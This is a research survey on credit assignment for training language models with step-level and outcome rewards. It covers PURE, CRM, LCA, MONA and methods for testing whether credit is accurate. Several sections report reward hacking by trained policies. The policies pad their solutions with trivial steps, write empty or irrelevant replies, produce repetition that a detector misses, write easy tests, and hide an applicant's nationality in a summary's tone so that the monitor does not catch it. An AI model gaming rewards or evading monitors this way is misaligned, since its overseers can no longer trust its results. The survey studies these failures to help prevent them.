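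The rule for combining step scores matters less when choosing among finished solutions than in training, where the policy can change how it writes to suit the rule. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares the product of the step scores with the last step's score alone for picking one of eight solutions. The two rules' average accuracies were within about a point of each other for all four models that wrote the solutions.

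### Why sums reward extra steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on MATH problems, adding the sum of each solution's PRM step scores to the reward for a correct answer. The model was less accurate than when trained with the answer reward alone. Its solutions grew longer and filled with tiny steps, some just a single word or emoji. In one solution, the steps "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but even low positive scores add to the sum, which reached 146.

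Penalising length didn't remove the problem. When Gao and colleagues repeated a middle step of a reference solution many times, the total rose well above the original's even with a length penalty. They propose two other corrections:

- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces positive results with 0, so a step can lose reward but never gain any.
- **Delta** rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which telescopes as in potential-based shaping.

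Both cap a solution's total, and both stabilised training for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that collect partial credit by repeating early steps. It penalises this more directly, using a judge that checks for circular reasoning and subtracts 0.3 if the solution loops without reaching the exact answer.

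### PURE: the worst step decides

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, trains on the minimum. It multiplies each step's score rᵢ by a weight before the reinforcement learning algorithm uses it:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the wrong average in the table gets 99.9 percent of the weight, so the weighted scores add up to about 0.1. The rest of the code stays the same, so each step's return is still the sum of the scores from that step onward, now weighted. Every step up to and including the worst one gets a return close to the worst step's score, and later steps get a return near zero.

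Cheng and colleagues show the difference on a nine-step solution from their training data, in which three steps plan and six try to solve the problem. Their PRM gives bad steps negative scores. Under summation, the three planning steps get returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six solving steps get negative returns. Training on these returns teaches the model to plan and never solve. Under PURE, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

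PURE therefore penalises sound steps for a later mistake, as outcome training does. With such sharp weights, it works much like GRPO with the worst step's score in place of R, except that steps after the worst one don't share its score. It gives a mistake and the correct steps before it almost the same credit, so the limit on the total probably explains more of its success than better credit within a solution does.

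The experiments used a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K and about 8,000 MATH problems. Three Qwen2.5 models trained with an outcome reward on every problem, with the PRM alone, or with the PRM plus an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of each run's best checkpoint on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome reward | PRM alone | PRM and 10% outcome rewards |
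|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

When step rewards from the same PRM were summed in the ordinary way, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, with or without outcome rewards. By step 80, the model's average score had fallen to about 30 percent, well below its starting point.

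The runs with PURE's rule matched the accuracy of outcome training on MATH problems in about 30 percent of the training steps, not counting the human labels used to train the PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the best result in the table, five points above outcome training, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, where its score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. That test has only 40 problems, so the rise represents nine more correct answers. The other two models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points, which is better evidence that a few outcome rewards help.

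### Three kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking was one of DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on PRMs, and Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds that they met during training:

- **Thinking without solving.** This is the planning habit that summation encourages. The minimum rule largely removes it.
- **One enormous step.** An early version of PURE subtracted the average step score of the other solutions from every step. A ten-step solution lost that average ten times and a one-step solution lost it once, so the model learned to put everything into a single step. Computing the baseline per token solved this.
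- **No steps at all.** The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A PRM reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening without seeing that no solution follows.

The last kind appeared in every run that used the PRM alone, at about step 270 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that algorithmic changes can delay but not prevent it, and recommend adding outcome rewards.

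A later rerun in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* casts doubt on how reliable that remedy is. It used PURE's code and the same three policies, but built the PRM on a different base model, with 14 billion parameters. With a PRM trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 updates and the 1.5-billion-parameter model after several hundred. The policies learned to write almost empty replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this for any of the three policies, and one run collapsed earlier with them than without them.

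A PRM trained without step labels was harder to exploit. Both mathematics models finished training on its scores with no sign of hacking, but Qwen2.5-7B still learned, after about 100 updates, to write one correct opening sentence and stop, which scored 0.94 to 0.99. When the researchers trained another PRM in the ordinary way on labels from the unsupervised one, the policy put its whole solution into one long step instead of writing nothing. They conclude that the labels affect the kind of hacking more than the training procedure does.

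We would expect the minimum rule to produce these short replies, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Continuing after a good opening is therefore worth the risk only if the policy is also rewarded for reaching the right answer. Summing the step scores has the opposite bias, toward longer replies.

Models can exploit the outcome reward too. In a run with doubled process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive solutions that happened to end with the right answer, so the checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving a reward of 0 to solutions that a detector flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the model began producing forms of repetition that the detector missed.

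Agents show a similar conflict between process and outcome rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a mixture of the two. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent continued to gather evidence with its tools and often stopped before producing a result. Similarly, the shopping agent learned to browse instead of buy, and CAPO's models wrote easy steps when the process penalty was too large. Reducing the weight of the video-editing agent's process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on the first three task types, barely above the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone.

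### Conditional reward modelling: multiplying probabilities

The product of ordinary PRM scores is hard to interpret, because a PRM may judge each step on its own and count one mistake several times. CRM, the conditional reward model introduced earlier, makes the product meaningful through the chain rule of probability. The chance that a whole solution stays on course is the chance that step 1 does, times the chance that step 2 does if step 1 did, and so on:

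S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

As before, hₜ is the predicted chance that step t makes success impossible. If the first three steps have h = 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, then S after step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08. CRM rewards each step with log(1 − hₜ), so the rewards add up to log S. No reward is ever positive, so padding can't raise the total.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the model to make S high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones, and to place the failure at the labelled step. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards, and the table shows its accuracy in percent.

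| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE, PRM alone | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| Outcome reward | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| PURE with outcome rewards | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| CRM with outcome rewards | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

CRM avoided the reward hacking that produced repetitive solutions with the ordinary PRM, and it needed no outcome rewards to train the policy. Its lead over outcome training was smaller on the three larger tests than on average, at 1.3 to 1.6 points. Most of the rest of the average lead came from competition sets of 30 or 40 problems. Adding outcome rewards lowered CRM's score on AIME 2024 by ten points, or only three problems.

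Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify the reward as potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. The usual guarantee that such shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply here, because log S isn't zero at the end of a solution. A policy could therefore still gain from wrong solutions that CRM rates highly.

CRM also depends on step labels. Its accuracy in choosing among 128 solutions fell from the earlier 56.6 percent to 47.6 percent with a tenth of the first-error labels, and to 38.2 percent with none, which is below the 44.8 percent for majority voting. Outcome labels and the chain rule alone were therefore not enough for CRM to pick good solutions.

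### Finding the weakest step from outcomes alone

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, try to manage without step labels. Their method, learnable credit assignment or LCA, trains a PRM to predict pₜ, the chance that the solution contains an error by step t. It combines the predictions into one for the whole solution,

P = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

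and trains P to match whether the final answer was wrong. The weights resemble PURE's, but here they help to train the PRM itself. As the model becomes more suspicious of a prefix, that prefix gets a larger share of the credit for the failure.

Using the largest pₜ alone would follow the weakest-link idea more closely, but it failed in preliminary tests. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model learned to judge only that one and gave every earlier prefix a meaningless score. LCA's weights are never zero, so every prefix contributes to the combined score.

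Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that the true step labels are the unique best fit when α is small enough and correct prefixes don't occur far more often in wrong solutions than in right ones. Their main experiments used α = 1. Since pₜ lies between 0 and 1, no prefix can then have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the weighting is closer to an average than to a weakest link. A larger α makes the PRM more likely to blame correct steps that precede an error.

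On ProcessBench, LCA averaged 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for PQM, the next-best method trained without human step labels. With a 3-billion-parameter model, LCA averaged 37.6 and the runner-up, an implicit PRM, averaged 30.9. These averages include the problems on which Jia, Fang and colleagues chose α. LCA was also slightly better at choosing among solutions, averaging 55.2 percent compared with 54.2 for the next method and 50.2 for majority voting.

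Human step labels remain more informative. In the Qwen team's earlier comparison, the PRM800K model scored 56.5 on the same benchmark, though it learned from different solutions. Data quality probably explains part of that gap, because in a test on PRM800K data with α = 0.2, LCA came close to a PRM trained on the step labels for the same solutions.

Nobody has yet reported using LCA to train a policy. It would suit PRIME's approach of retraining the PRM in every round, since it needs only final results. But it assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no errors, so if the policy reached right answers by faulty reasoning, the PRM would gradually learn to score that reasoning as correct.

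### How far ahead credit should reach

All these rules let a later score affect the credit of earlier steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a rule that prevents this. Each step's credit is its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the step will be, made before the results are known.

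MONA targets reward hacks that need several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the step that set up the hack credit for the final reward, but MONA does not, even if the overseer never notices the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments. They gave MONA and ordinary training the same step rewards, so the two differed only in how far back each reward credited earlier steps.

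- **Programming.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases, which earned a reward for being valid and correct, then code, which earned a reward for passing them. Ordinary training led to trivially easy tests and poor code. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan decisions.** The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor didn't notice. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and were about as accurate as they could be without it.
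- **A blocked camera.** An agent on a grid should push one box into a hole, but can score twice by first blocking the camera that ends the task. A fully short-sighted agent didn't learn to block it, and one that planned further ahead did.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms hacking rates of 91.5 percent for ordinary training and 0 percent for MONA in the released data from a neural-network version of the camera task.

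More accurate credit assignment wouldn't have prevented these hacks. Suppose a model raises its chance of passing the tests from 0.5 to 0.95 by writing easy ones. The exact advantage of that step is +0.45, because advantage measures progress towards the reward even when the reward is flawed. Any method that derives step credit from outcomes reproduces the flaws in the outcome check, and a more accurate estimate reproduces them more reliably.

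The loan experiment shows how easily approval can come to depend on outcomes again. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made the decision using the summary, and its reward became the summary's approval score, much as Math-Shepherd scores a step by completing the solution. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on what it led to. More generally, rewarding or penalising a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable evidence for overseers.

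With MONA, however, the policy can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had difficulty discovering AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. Letting credit reach a few steps ahead recovers some performance, especially when the approval is noisy, but it also made hacking more likely in the camera task.

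Approval must also be informative enough to learn from. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera task with a trained classifier and saw no hacking, but the best agent completed the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of runs, down from 99.9 percent with exact approval. Much of the gap may come from too little training, since these agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original.

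MONA doesn't stop a hack that fits into one step, such as code that hard-codes the expected test outputs, so each step must be short enough for the overseer to judge reliably. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought most systems of the time didn't need MONA and advised closer monitoring instead. They intended MONA for models whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

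## How to test whether credit is right

Developers usually judge a credit method by how well the trained policy performs. This makes sense if they only want a better policy, but it doesn't show that the credit was accurate, because other changes can produce the same gain.

A credit method can outscore a baseline for reasons other than better credit. One is extra computation. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) proposes a credit method that scored 61.7, compared with 57.5 for GRPO. With larger groups and no change to its credit, GRPO reached 60.2 in a single run, which closes almost two-thirds of the gap. Another reason is extra information, which helped SDPO beat GRPO even when every token in an attempt got the same credit. A third is a changed objective, as in PRIME, whose average update in effect adds the process reward model's overall score to the final reward.

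### Shuffling the credit

A simple control is to shuffle the scores among the steps of an attempt, which keeps their sizes but breaks the link between each score and its step. In the earlier experiment from *Coverage, Not Targeting*, shuffled credit did about as well as targeted credit, and both did worse than equal credit.

The checker in that experiment detected only changes to a database, so in 98 percent of attempts it credited all progress to one turn, the final write. Success required five to eight tool calls, including lookups of the order and product numbers used in that write, so the targeted credit ignored most of the necessary work. In a simulation of such chains, targeted credit beat equal credit only when the checker could verify more than about 80 percent of the necessary steps. This is evidence against a poor measure of progress, since exact advantages would have rewarded the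 lookups too.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite on ALFWorld. Shuffling its step scores lowered success from 96.9 to 88.5 percent, while credit for whole attempts alone gave 85.9 percent. About three-quarters of the gain from step scores therefore depended on which steps got which scores. However, those scores measure how unlikely the policy's actions were, not how much they contributed. A method can therefore pass the shuffle test without measuring contribution, as long as its scores mark useful places to train.

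### Credit as a contrast

Testing accuracy requires a definition of credit that someone can measure. Zhang's survey defines it as a contrast between two actions from the same state:

credit = E[R | take a, then continue] − E[R | take a′, then continue]

Here a is the action taken and a′ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. Both branches must continue under the same policy, turn limit, checker and rules for randomness.

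The credit for a step depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the problem about multiples of 7, suppose the policy succeeds 90 percent of the time after counting thirteen terms, 20 percent after counting fourteen, and 50 percent on average. The credit for the correct count is +0.7 compared with the wrong count, 0 compared with the same count worded differently, and +0.4 compared with an action drawn from the policy, which is the ordinary advantage. Two papers can therefore report different credits for the same step and both be correct, because they compare it with different alternatives.

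If training uses the contrast between an action and an alternative, the choice of alternative must not depend on the action taken. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with two actions that earn 0 and 1. If the rule always compares the action taken with itself, every contrast is 0 and the policy learns nothing.

Restoring the state gives an unbiased estimate of this contrast. The experimenter saves the state before the action, runs a, restores the state, runs a′, and lets both branches continue under the same rules. Zhang proves that the estimate is unbiased by showing that each branch is a sample of what the definition describes. Giving both branches the same random numbers can reduce the noise without changing the average. The difficulty in practice is making the two starting states the same.

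### When logs can't reveal the sign

Without restoration, an experimenter has only records of what happened. Zhang's counterexample shows how these records can fail. In one version, an agent repairs a server by restarting it or reinstalling its software. The agent can see a warning light, which is on half the time, but the log doesn't record it. The agent restarts the server when the light is on, reinstalls the software when the light is off, and always succeeds.

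| Light | Agent's action | Result | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restart | Success | Would fail | Would succeed |
| Off | Reinstall | Success | Would succeed | Would fail |

In world 1, restarting would always work and reinstalling would work half the time, so restarting should get a credit of +0.5 relative to reinstalling. In world 2, the success rates are reversed, so the credit should be −0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no method that uses only the logs can determine whether restarting was the better choice.

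The example depends on the agent seeing something the log leaves out. If the log contains everything the policy read, the policy's random choice between two actions can't depend on the hidden state. Comparing many attempts with the same history then gives the right difference in outcome between the two actions on average, provided both occur. The problem arises when a log omits screenshots, or mixes attempts by models of different ability without recording which model made each one.

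### Three ways to return to a point

Feeding text back to the model, resuming from its exact internal state and restoring an agent's environment are three different things. The internal state includes the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results the model stored for each token. Resuming from the internal state does not restore the environment.

Feeding the same text back to a model recreates its internal state only approximately. Computers round sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order varies with how many requests run together and with whether the model reads a prefix all at once or generated it token by token. The small differences occasionally change a later token, and the continuation can then end differently.

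*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems. At tokens where the model's top two choices were close, the experiment compared the chosen token with the runner-up, usually with four continuations of each. It made each comparison three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming the exact state and once by feeding the text back to the model. The table compares the second resumed run and the re-fed run with the first resumed run, for 636 estimates from a 7-billion-parameter model.

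| Method | Sign differs, including changes to or from 0 | Positive and negative swapped | Overlap in tokens with large credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state, second time | 15.1% | 1.1% | 0.84 |
| Text fed back | 33.8% | 3.9% | 0.68 |

The overlap is the number of tokens selected in both runs divided by the number selected in either. Feeding the text back added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement across six setups. All three runs were identical in the one setup where Matteson tested software that fixes the order of the additions.

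The errors averaged close to zero, so they should largely cancel in methods like VinePPO that average over many steps. Estimates from re-fed text are probably about as accurate as those from the exact state. Four continuations leave a lot of sampling noise either way, and re-feeding mainly prevents the same seeds from reproducing that noise. The noise matters more for methods that pick out a few critical tokens from a handful of continuations. Matteson recommends repeating an identical measurement to see how much it varies by itself.

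Environments can sometimes be restored exactly. Meng and colleagues checked about 40,000 restorations of a local search tool and found no mismatches in the saved state or in the tool's next response.

### Checking scores against replay

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) tested how reproducible restored-state measurements are. For each of 172 turns from ALFWorld attempts, Zhang compared the turn's action with four alternatives, using 16 continuations per action. Zhang then repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

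The two sets of credits had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.33. Only 3 of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero. A few large credits probably account for most of the agreement, while the order of the many small ones is mostly noise. Rankings within a single attempt were more consistent, with 103 of 150 untied pairs in the same order both times.

The study also compared replay with an adapted version of HCAPO's hindsight score, a check that the HCAPO paper did not include. The median rank correlation within an attempt was 0.02 for the hindsight score, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.11 for a 72-billion-parameter judge. These measurements used only three continuations per action, so even a good score might have had a low correlation. With 16 continuations, the median rose to 0.20 for the hindsight score and 0.78 for the judge, but most of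 the 43 attempts had too many ties to test the judge, and both estimates were very uncertain.

Another test shows why credit scores should be compared with a random choice of turn. It used the hindsight score to pick a turn in each of 30 failed attempts, then replaced the action there with one that had done better in earlier replays. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. Applying the same procedure at a randomly chosen turn did only 3.3 points worse, a difference that could easily have been chance. Most of the gain may therefore have come from trying other actions rather than from finding the right turn.

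Meng and colleagues avoided noisy references by building a small decision task in which they could calculate every credit exactly. Their method, PCCC-RL, predicts a credit d for each action and replays a random subset. If it replays an action with probability q and measures a contrast D, the credit becomes

d + (D − d)/q

Otherwise the credit stays at d. Averaged over 256 repetitions, the typical error was 0.116 for the predictions alone and 0.067 with the correction. Credit that is more accurate on average doesn't always give a better policy update, though. A simpler, biased version had a larger error of 0.092, but its update was closer to the exact one. The correction is right on average, but dividing by a small q makes individual corrections very large, and each update uses a single noisy batch.

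### Finding the first error

Step scorers are easier to test against labelled errors. *ProcessBench* (2024) asks a model to find the earliest error in a mathematical solution or conclude that every step is correct. Experts labelled the solutions, counting wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions as errors. They stopped at the first error because the correctness of later steps becomes ambiguous.

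As in the Qwen team's earlier comparison, scores depend heavily on the training labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports average scores of 27.7 for a PRM trained on repeated completions and 36.6 for one trained on progress scores. The Qwen team's filtered labels had produced a score of 73.5 in 2025. A PRM from the Qwen team's series was still the strongest overall in the September 2026 comparison by *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

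Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of errors and tasks:

- PRMBench asks for every wrong step, and Agent Error Bench asks for the earliest critical error in an agent's attempt, as *GPRM* (2026) describes.
- *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science, and records the type of each error and the reason for it.
- *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has human labels for agents that use tools, with a neutral label for exploration that didn't contribute.

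*AgentProcessBench* found that language models tend to approve too many steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found the same problem in PRMs, which often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones.

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a model measures how much each step contributes. In the earlier five-step solution, ProcessBench would test a model only on the wrong count, not on the repair that followed or the wrong average that did the most harm.

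An exact measure of credit could also do badly on ProcessBench. It would assign almost no blame to an error that the policy always corrects, and negative credit to a correct step that starts a harder route to the answer. *ForkGRPO* (2026) tracks quantities closer to contribution, such as how often a segment of an ultimately wrong answer raises the estimated chance of success.

*AgentProcessBench* reports that weaker agents can have a higher proportion of correct steps than stronger ones because they stop early, before their mistakes accumulate. This is another reason not to equate correct steps with useful ones.

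### What the papers report

Zhang's survey audited 42 papers on credit assignment. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents and multi-agent systems repeated their training runs to measure how much the results varied. Another 7 repeated only the evaluation, which misses differences between training runs, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty.

Of the 42 papers, 40 compared their method with one that gives credit to whole attempts. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and 21 quantified the extra resources their credit method used. These counts describe what the papers reported and don't measure how good the methods are. The 42 papers are also not a random sample.

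Results from different papers can't be combined into a ranking, because the models, data, budgets, checkers and versions of the environment differ. GRPO's success rate on WebShop varied by more than nine points across the hindsight papers described earlier, which is larger than many of the gains those papers report. An earlier version of the survey compiled such gains, but Zhang has since removed the compilation.

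### A matched experiment

A fair comparison would start every method from the same checkpoint, with the same data, optimiser, environment and checker, and change only the credit. It would also need a control for each of the other explanations:

| Possible source of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Extra computation | GRPO with the same total budget, spent on more rollouts |
| Extra information | The same judge or feedback, with equal credit for every step |
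| Uneven updates | The same step scores, shuffled within each attempt |
| A changed objective | The total of the step rewards, paid once at the end |
| A lucky training run | Repeated runs with matched random seeds |

The experiment could first check each method's credits against many continuations from restored states, measured twice. Each method would then make one update from the same batch of attempts. *Coverage, Not Targeting* explains that this is the only update where the methods differ in credit alone, because each policy collects its own data afterwards.

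Full training runs are still necessary because small differences can accumulate. When Meng and colleagues gave PCCC-RL and a competing method identical records for one update, PCCC-RL led by 0.12 percentage points on one question-answering task and 0.36 on another, both within the margin of error. Over full runs, it led a method with the same access to replays by 4.19 and 3.86 points.

Methods are usually run three times each, which is too few for a simple paired test. If two methods are equally good, there is still a 1 in 4 chance that one of them wins all three runs. The chance of a clean sweep drops below 5 percent only at six runs. Meng and colleagues used eight.

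The budget has to include all computation, not just generated tokens. With equal numbers of generated tokens, PCCC-RL used 14 percent more operations than ordinary training with the same cost limits. The experiment should also compare methods at several budgets, because their ranking can change with the budget. On the second task, two other methods overtook PCCC-RL at the largest amount of computation that all the methods reached.
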